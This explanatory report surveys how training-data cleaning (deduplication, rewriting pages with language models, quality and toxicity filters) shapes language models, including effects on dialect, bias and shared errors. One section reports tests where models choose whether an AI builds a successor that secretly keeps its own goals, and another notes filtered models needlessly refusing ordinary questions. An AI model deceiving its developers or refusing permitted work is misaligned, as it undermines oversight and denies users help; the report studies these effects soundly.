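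### Fairness in deduplication

Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, tested whether removing near-duplicates affects some groups more than others. They used SemDeDup, an existing method that finds images with similar content even if they are different photographs, to remove half of a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. They then trained one model on the full dataset and another on the remaining half.

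Scores on standard tasks changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers also tested how accurately the models recognised people in 52 roles, mostly occupations, and compared accuracy between groups. The average gap between masculine-looking and feminine-looking people rose from 10.4 to 11.3 points, and the largest gap for any one role rose from 30.3 to 34.6. The average gap between people with lighter and darker skin also rose, from 10.0 to 11.2, but gaps between age groups shrank slightly.

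The alternative, FairDeDup, changes only which duplicate the program keeps. It picks the image that best matches the group least represented so far. This reduced the largest gender gap to 29.8 points, slightly below the figure for the full dataset, but widened the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. Each dataset was used to train only one model, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, the experiment shows that standard test scores can stay the same while the treatment of groups changes, and that the rule for choosing between duplicates may matter.

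These results don't show what MinHash does to text, because MinHash compares wording, not meaning. The FineWeb paper doesn't show this either, because it compares deduplication methods by benchmark scores.

However, some text pipelines remove documents with similar meanings. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, included this step in a pipeline modelled on ones from IBM and NVIDIA. At a loose enough threshold, this step could treat a dialect report and a standard English report of the same sports match as duplicates. The rule for choosing which one to keep would then determine which variety of English the model is trained on.

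### How and why developers rewrite pages

To rewrite a page, a developer gives it to a language model with an instruction such as "turn this into a list of questions and answers". The output joins or replaces the original page in the training data. Maini and colleagues distinguish this rephrasing from asking a model to write textbooks or stories from scratch, which costs more and depends more on the model's existing knowledge. They report that rephrasing became the dominant approach in 2025, and name Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose makers reported using or benefiting from it. Much of the text that DatologyAI supplied to Arcee was also made this way.

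Developers rewrite web text partly because they are running out of good text, and partly because the web has little text in the forms that users want. Maini and colleagues estimate that only 2.7% of web data is conversational, although chat is a major use of the models. Rewriting also lets a developer use the same facts several times without repeating the same words. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA applied five rewriting instructions to pages that its classifiers had put in the second-best quality group, and got 2.1 trillion new tokens.

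*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of rewriting web pages by training many small models on 21 billion tokens each, usually half rewritten text and half original web pages. A model trained only on the *DataComp-LM* dataset averaged 13.8 out of 100 across 12 benchmarks. Rewriting pages as tutorials raised the average to 14.3, as tables to 14.8 and as mathematics problems to 15.3. Paraphrasing pages in the style of Wikipedia lowered it to 13.1.

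Rewriting models with about one billion parameters generally did as well as models more than ten times their size, so rewriting takes little compute. The team used a single model with 1.7 billion parameters to produce FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, which means every developer who trains on FinePhrase gets text written by the same model.

Rewriting can also bring back pages that a quality classifier would remove. Niklaus and colleagues took pages that had scored 0 or 1 on FineWeb-Edu's five-point scale, rewrote them as tutorials and used them to replace half of a set of high-scoring pages. The average benchmark score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. The football post might return to the training data this way, as a tutorial on defending corners or a problem about average attendance. The rewrite would probably keep the match score but drop the dialect, the swearing and the complaints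 about the referee.

### What rewriting removes

The clearest measured loss is variety. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), several models polished or rephrased human-written texts, which kept their meaning but varied less in style. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) reports that a Llama model's rephrasings were far more predictable than the originals, with more even sentence lengths. The amount of change depends on the model, as a second model that produces text by a different method stayed much closer to the original wording.

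Rewriting also makes a writer's native language harder to detect. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), classifiers were worse at identifying writers' native languages from their English scientific writing after a language model had rewritten it. Scientific writing was growing more uniform before language models, but the rewriting had a larger effect than the change between time periods.

The evidence on dialect is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six models preferred a standard English ending or one in African American Language (AAL) for tweets that began in AAL. All six favoured standard English overall. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The experiment tested how models continue a text rather than how they rewrite one, but it suggests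 that a rewriting model will drift towards standard English unless the instruction prevents it.

Common rewriting instructions differ in whether they preserve the original style. One that Niklaus and colleagues tested, originally from NVIDIA, is to write in the formal English of Wikipedia. Another is to plan an improved version and write it in the original author's voice, and a third is to continue the text in the same style. The loss of dialect therefore depends partly on which instruction a data-cleaning service chooses.

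Benchmarks can measure some of the losses. Niklaus and colleagues found that models trained partly on rewritten text scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even as their average scores rose. When the text was rewritten as tables, the HellaSwag score fell from 9.3 to 7.7. Leaving out the original web pages altogether lowered the averages too, by two points for text rewritten as tutorials. They attribute this to the variety of language on the web, which the rewriting model couldn't reproduce. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep a good share of human writing. Still, any mix with 10–90% rewritten text beat the DataComp-LM dataset, and the best results came at 60–80%.

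Repetitive output is a related problem. When Niklaus and colleagues asked for mathematics problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from a Qwen 3 model began with the same word. The outputs of SmolLM2, the model they chose for FinePhrase, had 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, SmolLM2 gave a complete solution 68% of the time, compared with 100% for Qwen 3, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. The researchers attribute this to the text's variety, but SmolLM2's makers had also trained it specifically to rewrite text, which may account for some of the difference.

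It is harder to tell whether rewriting removes minority viewpoints. A model could turn an angry complaint into a neutral summary, or drop one side's reasons to shorten a page. To measure this, researchers would have to compare the opinions in each page before and after rewriting, but the experiments above mostly compared style or benchmark scores.

The closest evidence is about text that models write from scratch. Tripto and colleagues had 35 models write comments for YouTube videos and compared them with comments from 2018 and 2019. Comments from a single model were repetitive and missed some of the subjects that people had raised. Using several models and assigning each one a subject or attitude helped, but the human comments were still the most varied. Rewriting should lose less variety because it starts with a human's text.

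Rewriting can also reduce bias. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes synthetic training text for Indian languages, compared Hindi web pages with textbook-style passages that a model had generated from them. Measured religious bias fell from 1.43 in the web pages to 1.14 in the generated text, on a standard test of how strongly words for different groups are associated with other words, such as pleasant or unpleasant ones. Gender bias was high in four of the seven styles of generated text, and highest in stories. The same service could therefore reduce one bias and introduce another, depending on the style a customer orders.

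### Do filters prefer machine-written text?

If a developer filters text after rewriting it, the rewritten pages may have an advantage. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewording pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their quality scores. *It's All Training* (2026) compares whole datasets, using the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 100 documents from each. SYNTH, a fully synthetic dataset, averaged 2.23, compared with 1.64 for text from Wikipedia and 1.49 for Common Corpus, an open dataset. SYNTH's documents consist of questions, reasoning and answers, so they may score well simply because they resemble lessons.

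The models that supply ratings for such classifiers may also favor machine-written text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama models rated summaries written by people and by other models. On average, the larger one rated the human summaries 1.06 points lower than the machine-written ones, and the smaller one rated them 0.57 points lower. The human summaries may have been worse. But if Llama models do prefer machine-written text, FineWeb-Edu's classifier may have picked up that preference, because it learned from a Llama model's ratings.

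NVIDIA found a similar fault after it had started training Nemotron 3 Nano. It had used a model to translate foreign-language pages into English, then selected the best with its quality classifiers. Some translated advertisements and everyday conversations scored highly despite containing little information. The translation may have given them a tidy style that raised their scores, although NVIDIA doesn't identify the cause.

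Tripto and colleagues found no general preference for machine text. They grouped comments into longer documents and ran them through their pipeline, which included several filters and two kinds of deduplication. The pipeline kept the largest shares of the human comments and the most varied machine comments. Both scored about equally low on educational value. Machine comments mostly scored in the middle of the quality scale, while human comments were more spread out.

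These results are consistent if the classifiers respond more to style than to whether a person or a model wrote the text. A classifier that selects for lessons gives high scores to machine-written lessons but not to machine-written YouTube comments. Developers mostly ask models for tutorials, questions and answers, and encyclopedic prose, so machine-written text will usually score higher than human writing.

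### Traits that pass from one model to another

A rewriting model might also pass on preferences that no reader could see in its text. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it produce data, such as number sequences, that never explicitly mentioned the animal. A "student" model trained on the data then favoured the same animal.

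As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises, the main condition is that the teacher and student must share a base model. Models that start from the same weights respond to training in similar ways. A small adjustment that makes a teacher favour owls also slightly changes which numbers it produces, and training a student with the same starting weights to produce those numbers pushes its weights in the same direction. In a model with different starting weights, the same numbers may have no connection to owls.

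This condition greatly limits the risk from a shared data-cleaning service. A developer such as Arcee trains its model from scratch, so the model doesn't share starting weights with whichever model rewrote the data. The risk is higher for a company that further trains an existing open model. For example, NVIDIA rephrased text with a Qwen3 model, so a company that trained the same model on that text would come much closer to meeting the condition.

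Researchers now disagree about whether the condition is absolute. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer without them. They trained small models on number sequences and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. They then measured how much the probability of naming that animal had risen in those cases:

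| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison student | Typical rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same design, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer also occurred between different models, but it was much weaker and less reliable. The strongest cases often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Preferences passed between different models much more consistently in another experiment, where students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A data-cleaning service that delivers only text doesn't give its customers those probabilities, so the number experiments are the better comparison.

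Prose may carry more of a model's preferences than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two other papers from 2026 in which preferences passed between different families of models through prose that researchers had already filtered. Prose, including rewritten web pages, can contain hints that a filter for explicit mentions misses. Most of this research concerns preferences for things like animals, trees and colours, so it's unclear how well political or moral attitudes would transfer, especially when a customer mixes the rewritten text with trillions of other tokens.

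A student may end up with a different preference from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers that favoured one colour sometimes raised a student's preference for a related colour more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. An auditor who tested customers' models only for the rewriting model's known biases could therefore miss a change caused by the rewritten text.

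## How much of a filter's effect survives in the finished model

Removing dialect writing from the training data affects a model's values only if it changes how the finished model behaves. It might not if enough dialect remains for the model to learn from, or if post-training reshapes the model's answers so much that the missing text makes no difference.

The best test is to train two models identically except for the filter and compare them. Few teams can afford to do this often. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about $35,000 per model, for models with only 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Most of the experiments below therefore use small models and train each one once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. Experiments that add unusual text to the training data are weaker evidence about filters,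 and correlations between a model's data and its answers are weaker still.

### Quality and toxicity filters at several strengths

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran the broadest early set of these comparisons in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in age, sources or filtering. For their main comparisons, they used a copy of C4 made without its blocklist.

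Their quality filter was the classifier Google used for its PaLM model. This classifier compares web pages with Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Their toxicity filter was Perspective. They tried several thresholds for each filter, and also ran each in reverse, removing the highest-quality or the least toxic pages. They then finetuned every model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) and tested it on question answering. The table compares the results with those of a model trained on all the text.

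| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, threshold 0.975 | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, 0.95 | 84% | +1.0% |
| Quality, 0.9 | 73% | +1.2% |
| Quality, 0.7 | 46% | +0.7% |
| Quality, reversed | 73% | −3.1% |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity, 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity, 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
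| Toxicity, 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity, reversed | 92% | +1.7% |

Even a quality filter that removed more than half of the text slightly improved the average score. Questions about books were the main exception, and scores on them fell 6.7% at the strictest setting. Toxicity filtering lowered the average score at every threshold except the mildest, though some of that loss may come from having less text to learn from.

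The models trained on text most heavily filtered for toxicity wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising it. Models trained with the reversed filter were the best at recognising it. This is a problem for a service that supplies one toxicity filter to everybody, because a company building a children's tutor mostly wants a model that doesn't write toxic text, while a company building a tool for forum moderators needs one that can recognise it.

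The quality filter made models more likely to write toxic text, which its designers presumably didn't want. Books may be part of the reason, because they scored high on quality but had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reversed quality filter also increased toxic writing. A customer who buys a filter only to raise benchmark scores may also change the tone of the model's writing.

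Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to choose which pages to remove and to score what the models wrote, which weakens their toxicity results. Perspective has given harmless AAL sentences high toxicity scores, so a model might score as less toxic merely because it had stopped writing in AAL.

Finetuning did not erase the effects of pretraining. The clearest evidence comes from a test of the data's age. Researchers pretrained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then finetuned and tested them on examples from particular years. Each year of mismatch between the finetuning examples and the test lowered scores by about 2.8 points on average. Each year of mismatch between the pretraining text and the test lowered them by about 0.4 points, roughly a seventh as much, even when the finetuning examples were from the same year as the test.

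### Worse predictions for minority groups

None of those tests measured dialect. The most relevant evidence comes from two 2021 papers, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* and one led by Xu. Longpre and colleagues summarise them as showing that methods for making a model less toxic, including data filters, can make it worse at predicting the language of underrepresented communities. A model that predicts AAL badly is probably also more likely to misinterpret it.

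Dropping the filter wouldn't necessarily help AAL speakers. The first paper found that controlling the model's output with a toxicity classifier reduced toxicity more than filtering its training data did, but Xu's team found that this approach gave the worst predictions for underrepresented communities. A developer who keeps all the dialect text in pretraining and then screens the model's answers with a biased classifier could serve AAL speakers worse than one who filtered the data.

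Both papers predate the post-training that turns today's models into chatbots. Most of the newer experiments include some form of later training, but they test knowledge of biology and medicine, toxic language, and behavior in the role of an AI rather than dialect. A direct test for dialect would pretrain two models, one with a filter such as FineWeb-Edu's and one without, give them the same post-training, and have AAL speakers use both.

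### Knowledge that is hard to put back

Filters can remove factual knowledge very effectively. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a model without knowledge related to biological weapons, and tested for that knowledge using questions on safer, closely related biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological words, or 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining run. They replaced the removed documents with other text so that every model trained on the same amount.

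The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, while their scores on unrelated subjects held up. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the knowledge, using about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. One of them failed quickly even when the extra training used ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

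The filtered models could still use the missing information if a question came with a passage containing the answer. A model that never trained on pages about small football clubs could presumably answer questions about them by using a search engine, but someone would first have to realise that the model needed to search.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and compared removing whole documents about medicine with removing only the medical tokens.

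With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. With token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth. Models trained with either filter scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Token filtering also did less harm to the models' ability in other subjects. In tests on 521-million-parameter models, it could remove as much medical ability as document filtering and leave the models better at predicting biology papers. Dolma's sentence-level filter may have a similar advantage over C4's blocklist.

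Both teams were trying to remove nearly everything on a subject. Ordinary cleaning leaves some dialect behind, though, and a small amount of text can teach a model a lot. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which picked up basic French from scraps of it in English pages. A model might learn to understand AAL from scraps too, but it would have less chance to learn how an AAL speaker writes a job application, a history essay or a match report.

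### Removing text about AI

Values also include what a model treats as acceptable, which is different from what it knows. Tice and colleagues tested whether a model's behavior in the role of an AI depends on the descriptions of AI in its training data. The web has many stories about hostile machines, as well as research on AI systems that deceive people. They used word lists to remove most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with more of the remaining text.

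The models then chose between two possible actions in thousands of invented scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can build a system that follows the developers' specification, or one that keeps the AI's own goals and only appears to follow the specification. The second choice is misaligned, meaning it conflicts with what the developers intend. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the filtered model 31% of the time.

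Next, both models went through the same post-training. It used about two million example conversations, followed by preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The gap between the models shrank, but by how much depended on the instruction that introduced the questions:

| Stage and instruction | Unfiltered model, misaligned choices | Filtered model, misaligned choices | Gap in points |
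|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training, told it is an AI | 44.7% | 30.9% | 13.8 |
| After, told it is an AI assistant | 41.0% | 31.4% | 9.6 |
| After, told it is a helpful AI assistant | 40.3% | 32.5% | 7.8 |
| After, told it is helpful, honest and harmless | 33.5% | 27.7% | 5.8 |
| After, told only how to answer | 34.9% | 30.8% | 4.1 |

The second row uses the instruction most like the first row's, and by that comparison about 70% of the gap survived. When the added instruction didn't mention AI, about 30% survived. A separate set of questions drawn from textbooks gave similar figures, 73% and 26%.

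There are two reasons to be cautious about these percentages. Each pair of actions appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour one position, so part of its 45% may come from choosing by position rather than from stories about hostile machines. The safety examples in the post-training were also mostly about misuse and toxic language, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. Examples on those subjects might have closed more of the gap.

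Post-training had a much larger effect on personality. It removed most of the differences that pretraining had produced in the models' answers to questionnaires on traits such as narcissism. One trait of a model can therefore survive post-training much better than another.

### Adding text, good and bad

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering. Tice and colleagues generated documents in which AI systems face difficult choices and behave well, and made them about 1% of the training data. The share of misaligned choices fell to 9% before post-training. After post-training, it was 12% when the model was told it was an AI assistant. An addition this small would be easy for a service that already supplies synthetic text, such as DatologyAI, whose rephrased pages made up a far larger share of Arcee's data.

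When the team added documents about misaligned AI systems throughout pretraining, as 1% of the data, misaligned choices rose to 51%. But after post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 41% for the model with no added documents. When the team added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the finished models chose the misaligned action about 47% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model. The team doesn't have a firm explanation for either result.

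A model may need some experience of bad behaviour before later training can teach it to avoid that behaviour. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same C4 text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

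This table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on a test that includes hateful prompts about minority groups:

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Finetuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

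Without any correction, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With each correction, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the model trained without it. The advantage was small for finetuning and large for steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than it damaged the other model's. With steering, toxicity was lowest when around 10% of the training text came from 4chan, so adding more didn't always help.

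Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal signals. A model has more concepts than independent directions, so some of them have to overlap. The researchers measured a concept's entanglement by comparing its direction, *v*, with those of all the others:

entanglement of concept *i* = the largest |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| for any other concept *j*

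A concept's entanglement ranges from 0, when it overlaps with no other concept, to 1, when it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. Consistent with this, simple classifiers reading Olmo-1B's internal signals detected toxic text slightly better when the model's training data included 4chan. If toxicity overlaps with many harmless concepts, pushing the model away from it also disturbs those concepts.

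These results support the earlier finding that toxicity filters make models worse at recognising abuse. They are a weaker argument for keeping everything a toxicity classifier flags. The added text was 4chan posts, but real filters also remove medical pages, dialect and advertisements, which the experiment didn't test. A developer might also get the same benefit from a smaller, carefully labelled sample of abuse.

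### Why toxicity differs from medicine

Filtering works well on biology but poorly on toxicity. To investigate this difference, O'Brien and colleagues tested models that a team led by Maini had pretrained on text filtered for harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to make harmful than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several bad examples could still elicit harmful responses.

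O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way. A model needs precise facts to explain how a particular virus spreads, and because those facts appear in a small share of documents, a filter can remove nearly all of them. Insulting someone takes only a general idea of rudeness and common words, which a filter can't remove. The researchers present this as a hypothesis. They pretrained models only to test filtering knowledge and relied on the other team's models for propensities, so they didn't compare the two under the same conditions.

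Rathi and Radford report a result that fits the hypothesis. They trained their models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. A model trained on data with all the medical tokens replaced refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. They think the filtered model learned this easily because it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction doesn't work for toxic language, because the same words also appear in harmless sentences.

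Document filtering did worse, producing a model that refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. A filter can therefore change how a model responds to later training, even training unrelated to the filter's purpose. If this also happens with other subjects, two developers who use the same safety examples could get different amounts of needless refusal because they cleaned their data differently.

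### Can post-training override the filter?

Many people use models only as chatbots, which developers have trained after pretraining to be polite and to avoid taking sides. If this later training determines the opinions a chatbot expresses, a shared cleaning service would have much less influence over those opinions.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for this view in *Value Drifts*. They tracked the answers of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, during post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with its classifications 92% of the time.

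Finetuning on example answers changed the models' stances quickly. The researchers used examples from either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca barely raised its share of neutral answers but raised its share of supportive ones by 15 points. The base model was identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the examples.

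Preference training usually changed the models' views less. The researchers attribute this to the standard dataset, in which the preferred and rejected answers tend to take similar stances. But on climate change, supportive answers rose by 1 to 27 points, depending on the training method. Preference training could also reshape the models' views when it used a special dataset whose preferred and rejected answers took clearly different stances.

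This shows that post-training can change stated opinions a lot. It doesn't show how much pretraining contributes, because Bhatia and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data. They left that question for later work. To measure a filter's effect, they would have needed base models that differed only in filtering.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about a different kind of trait, cognitive biases. These are systematic errors in judgement, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. To separate the effects of pretraining, finetuning data and random variation in training, the researchers scored each model's biases and looked at which models had similar profiles. They found that pretraining was the main cause of the biases and that random variation had a small effect.

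The two results can both be right. A finetuning set may contain thousands of answers that show a model how to discuss immigration, and the model can copy their stance. The same set probably contains few examples that correct how irrelevant details affect the model's decisions, so those habits from pretraining are more likely to survive. The *Alignment Pretraining* results partly fit this pattern, because the safety examples in post-training didn't cover the kinds of conduct the questions tested.

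*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports a correlation between political skew in pretraining data and the stances of base models. This is comparatively weak evidence that a filter's effect survives in the finished model. Even if the data caused those stances, a modest amount of finetuning could change what the models say about immigration. A political imbalance in a cleaned dataset may therefore be easier to fix later than missing knowledge, provided that the developer notices the imbalance and has suitable examples.

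Handling a dialect well takes both knowledge and propensities. Understanding AAL requires knowing its grammar and vocabulary, and a model whose pretraining data had nearly all AAL filtered out would probably need a lot of new text to learn them. Treating AAL speakers with respect is closer to a propensity, which finetuning can influence. A developer who finetunes only on polite example answers could end up with a chatbot that is friendly to AAL speakers but still misunderstands them. It might also keep marking down their job applications, since politeness in conversation doesn't guarantee fair judgements elsewhere.

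### Small models and large ones

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the ones most people use, and it's unclear whether the effects would be weaker or stronger in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. In the experiments on the age of training data, outdated pretraining text hurt the performance of 1.5-billion-parameter models but had no reliable effect on models with 20 million parameters. Tice and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that larger models tend more strongly to revert to behavior learned in pretraining.

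But the best-known developers do far more post-training than Tice and colleagues could afford. The first stage of post-training in their experiment used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 550 billion used before it. They also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Leading laboratories now use it widely, and it could weaken a filter's effect more than training on example answers does. It could also leave the effect unchanged if none of the rewards depend on the behaviour in question. For example, a reward for solving mathematics problems is unlikely to teach a model anything about AAL.

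## What changes when many models depend on one cleaner

If one chatbot misunderstands African American Language (AAL), its users can try another, but switching helps only if the other developer kept the text that the first one removed. A biased filter does harm even if only one developer uses it, but when developers share it, every alternative chatbot may have the same problem.

### Five developers and one kind of page

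Suppose five developers each filter the web, and each filter has a 0.2 probability (an invented number) of dropping a certain kind of page, such as sports reports written in dialect. If the five filters err independently, the chance that all five models lack these pages is 0.2^5 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five developers use one filter with the same settings, the chance is 0.2. The average number of models without the pages is 5 × 0.2 = 1 in both cases.

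| Models that lack the pages | Five independent filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 80% |
| One | 41.0% | 0% |
| Two | 20.5% | 0% |
| Three | 5.1% | 0% |
| Four | 0.6% | 0% |
| All five | 0.03% | 20% |

Someone who picks a model at random has a 20% chance of getting one that wasn't trained on the pages, whether or not the developers share a filter. If they do share one, that person can't solve the problem by switching, because none of the other four models was trained on the pages either. If the filters are independent, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other four was.

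Real filters are somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim, and it works equally well for two filters that drop the same page. If the filters drop it with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then:

chance that both drop it = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

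When both probabilities are 20%, the joint probability is 4% for independent filters, 12% for filters with a correlation of 0.5, and 20% for identical filters. Developers who copy rules from the same papers already have correlated errors, so moving to one provider would add less to their risk. It would add more for toxicity filters, if the open filters are typical, because profanity-check flagged only about a third of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test.

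Leaving a page out of every model's training data is a loss only if the page was worth keeping. Spam isn't, so there is no need for an alternative model trained on more of it.

### Theory from hiring

Most of the theory on shared algorithms is about hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms, each hiring one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and the second can't hire the person the first has taken.

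If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm always gets the applicant ranked second on the shared list. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it will sometimes disagree about who is best and can still hire its first choice. Under two fairly mild conditions on how rankings go wrong, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms are on their own, there is a more accurate algorithm that leaves them worse off together. Each firm would do better to use it whatever the other does, but the two would hire better people on average if neither used it, even when the algorithm works properly.

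The loss may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves other models of algorithmic monoculture for later work.

The theorem also doesn't carry over well to data cleaning, because an applicant can take only one of the two jobs, while any number of developers can train on the same page. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that a shared cleaner would make models worse on average. The more relevant worry from hiring is that an applicant whom the shared algorithm scores poorly gets rejected everywhere.

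### Tests of shared data and shared models

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a way to measure this kind of lockout:

homogenization = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (share expected if the systems failed independently)

A value of 1 means that the systems fail the same people no more often than chance would predict. In the five-developer example, which uses pages instead of people, a shared filter gives 0.2 ÷ 0.00032 = 625.

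They then tested whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. In one experiment, they used US census records to train three simple models to predict whether a person had a job, their income relative to the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same sample of people or each on a separate sample. They repeated this comparison with other datasets, including German credit records.

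Sharing a sample generally made the models fail more of the same people, although there were exceptions. Average error rates were almost the same either way, so a developer who checked only a model's accuracy would not have noticed the overlap. In the census data, the extra shared failures mostly affected scattered individuals and hardly showed up in comparisons between racial groups.

Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. On a task with photographs of faces, models built on CLIP, a large image model, shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that CLIP's much larger training set kept the models from learning quirks of the small set of face photographs. A shared component can therefore reduce shared failures if it is good enough.

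These experiments are only a rough guide to shared cleaning. Their separate samples came from the same source, whereas two cleaning pipelines can produce quite different kinds of text. A shared cleaner might therefore have a larger effect than a shared sample did. But predicting someone's health insurance from census answers is very different from training a language model on trillions of words.

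### How alike today's models are

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models.

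Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and 75% if every firm had ranked applicants identically. Some of these rejections presumably reflect fair agreement about weak applicants.

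Choosing models from different families does little to keep them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal signals. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the signals.

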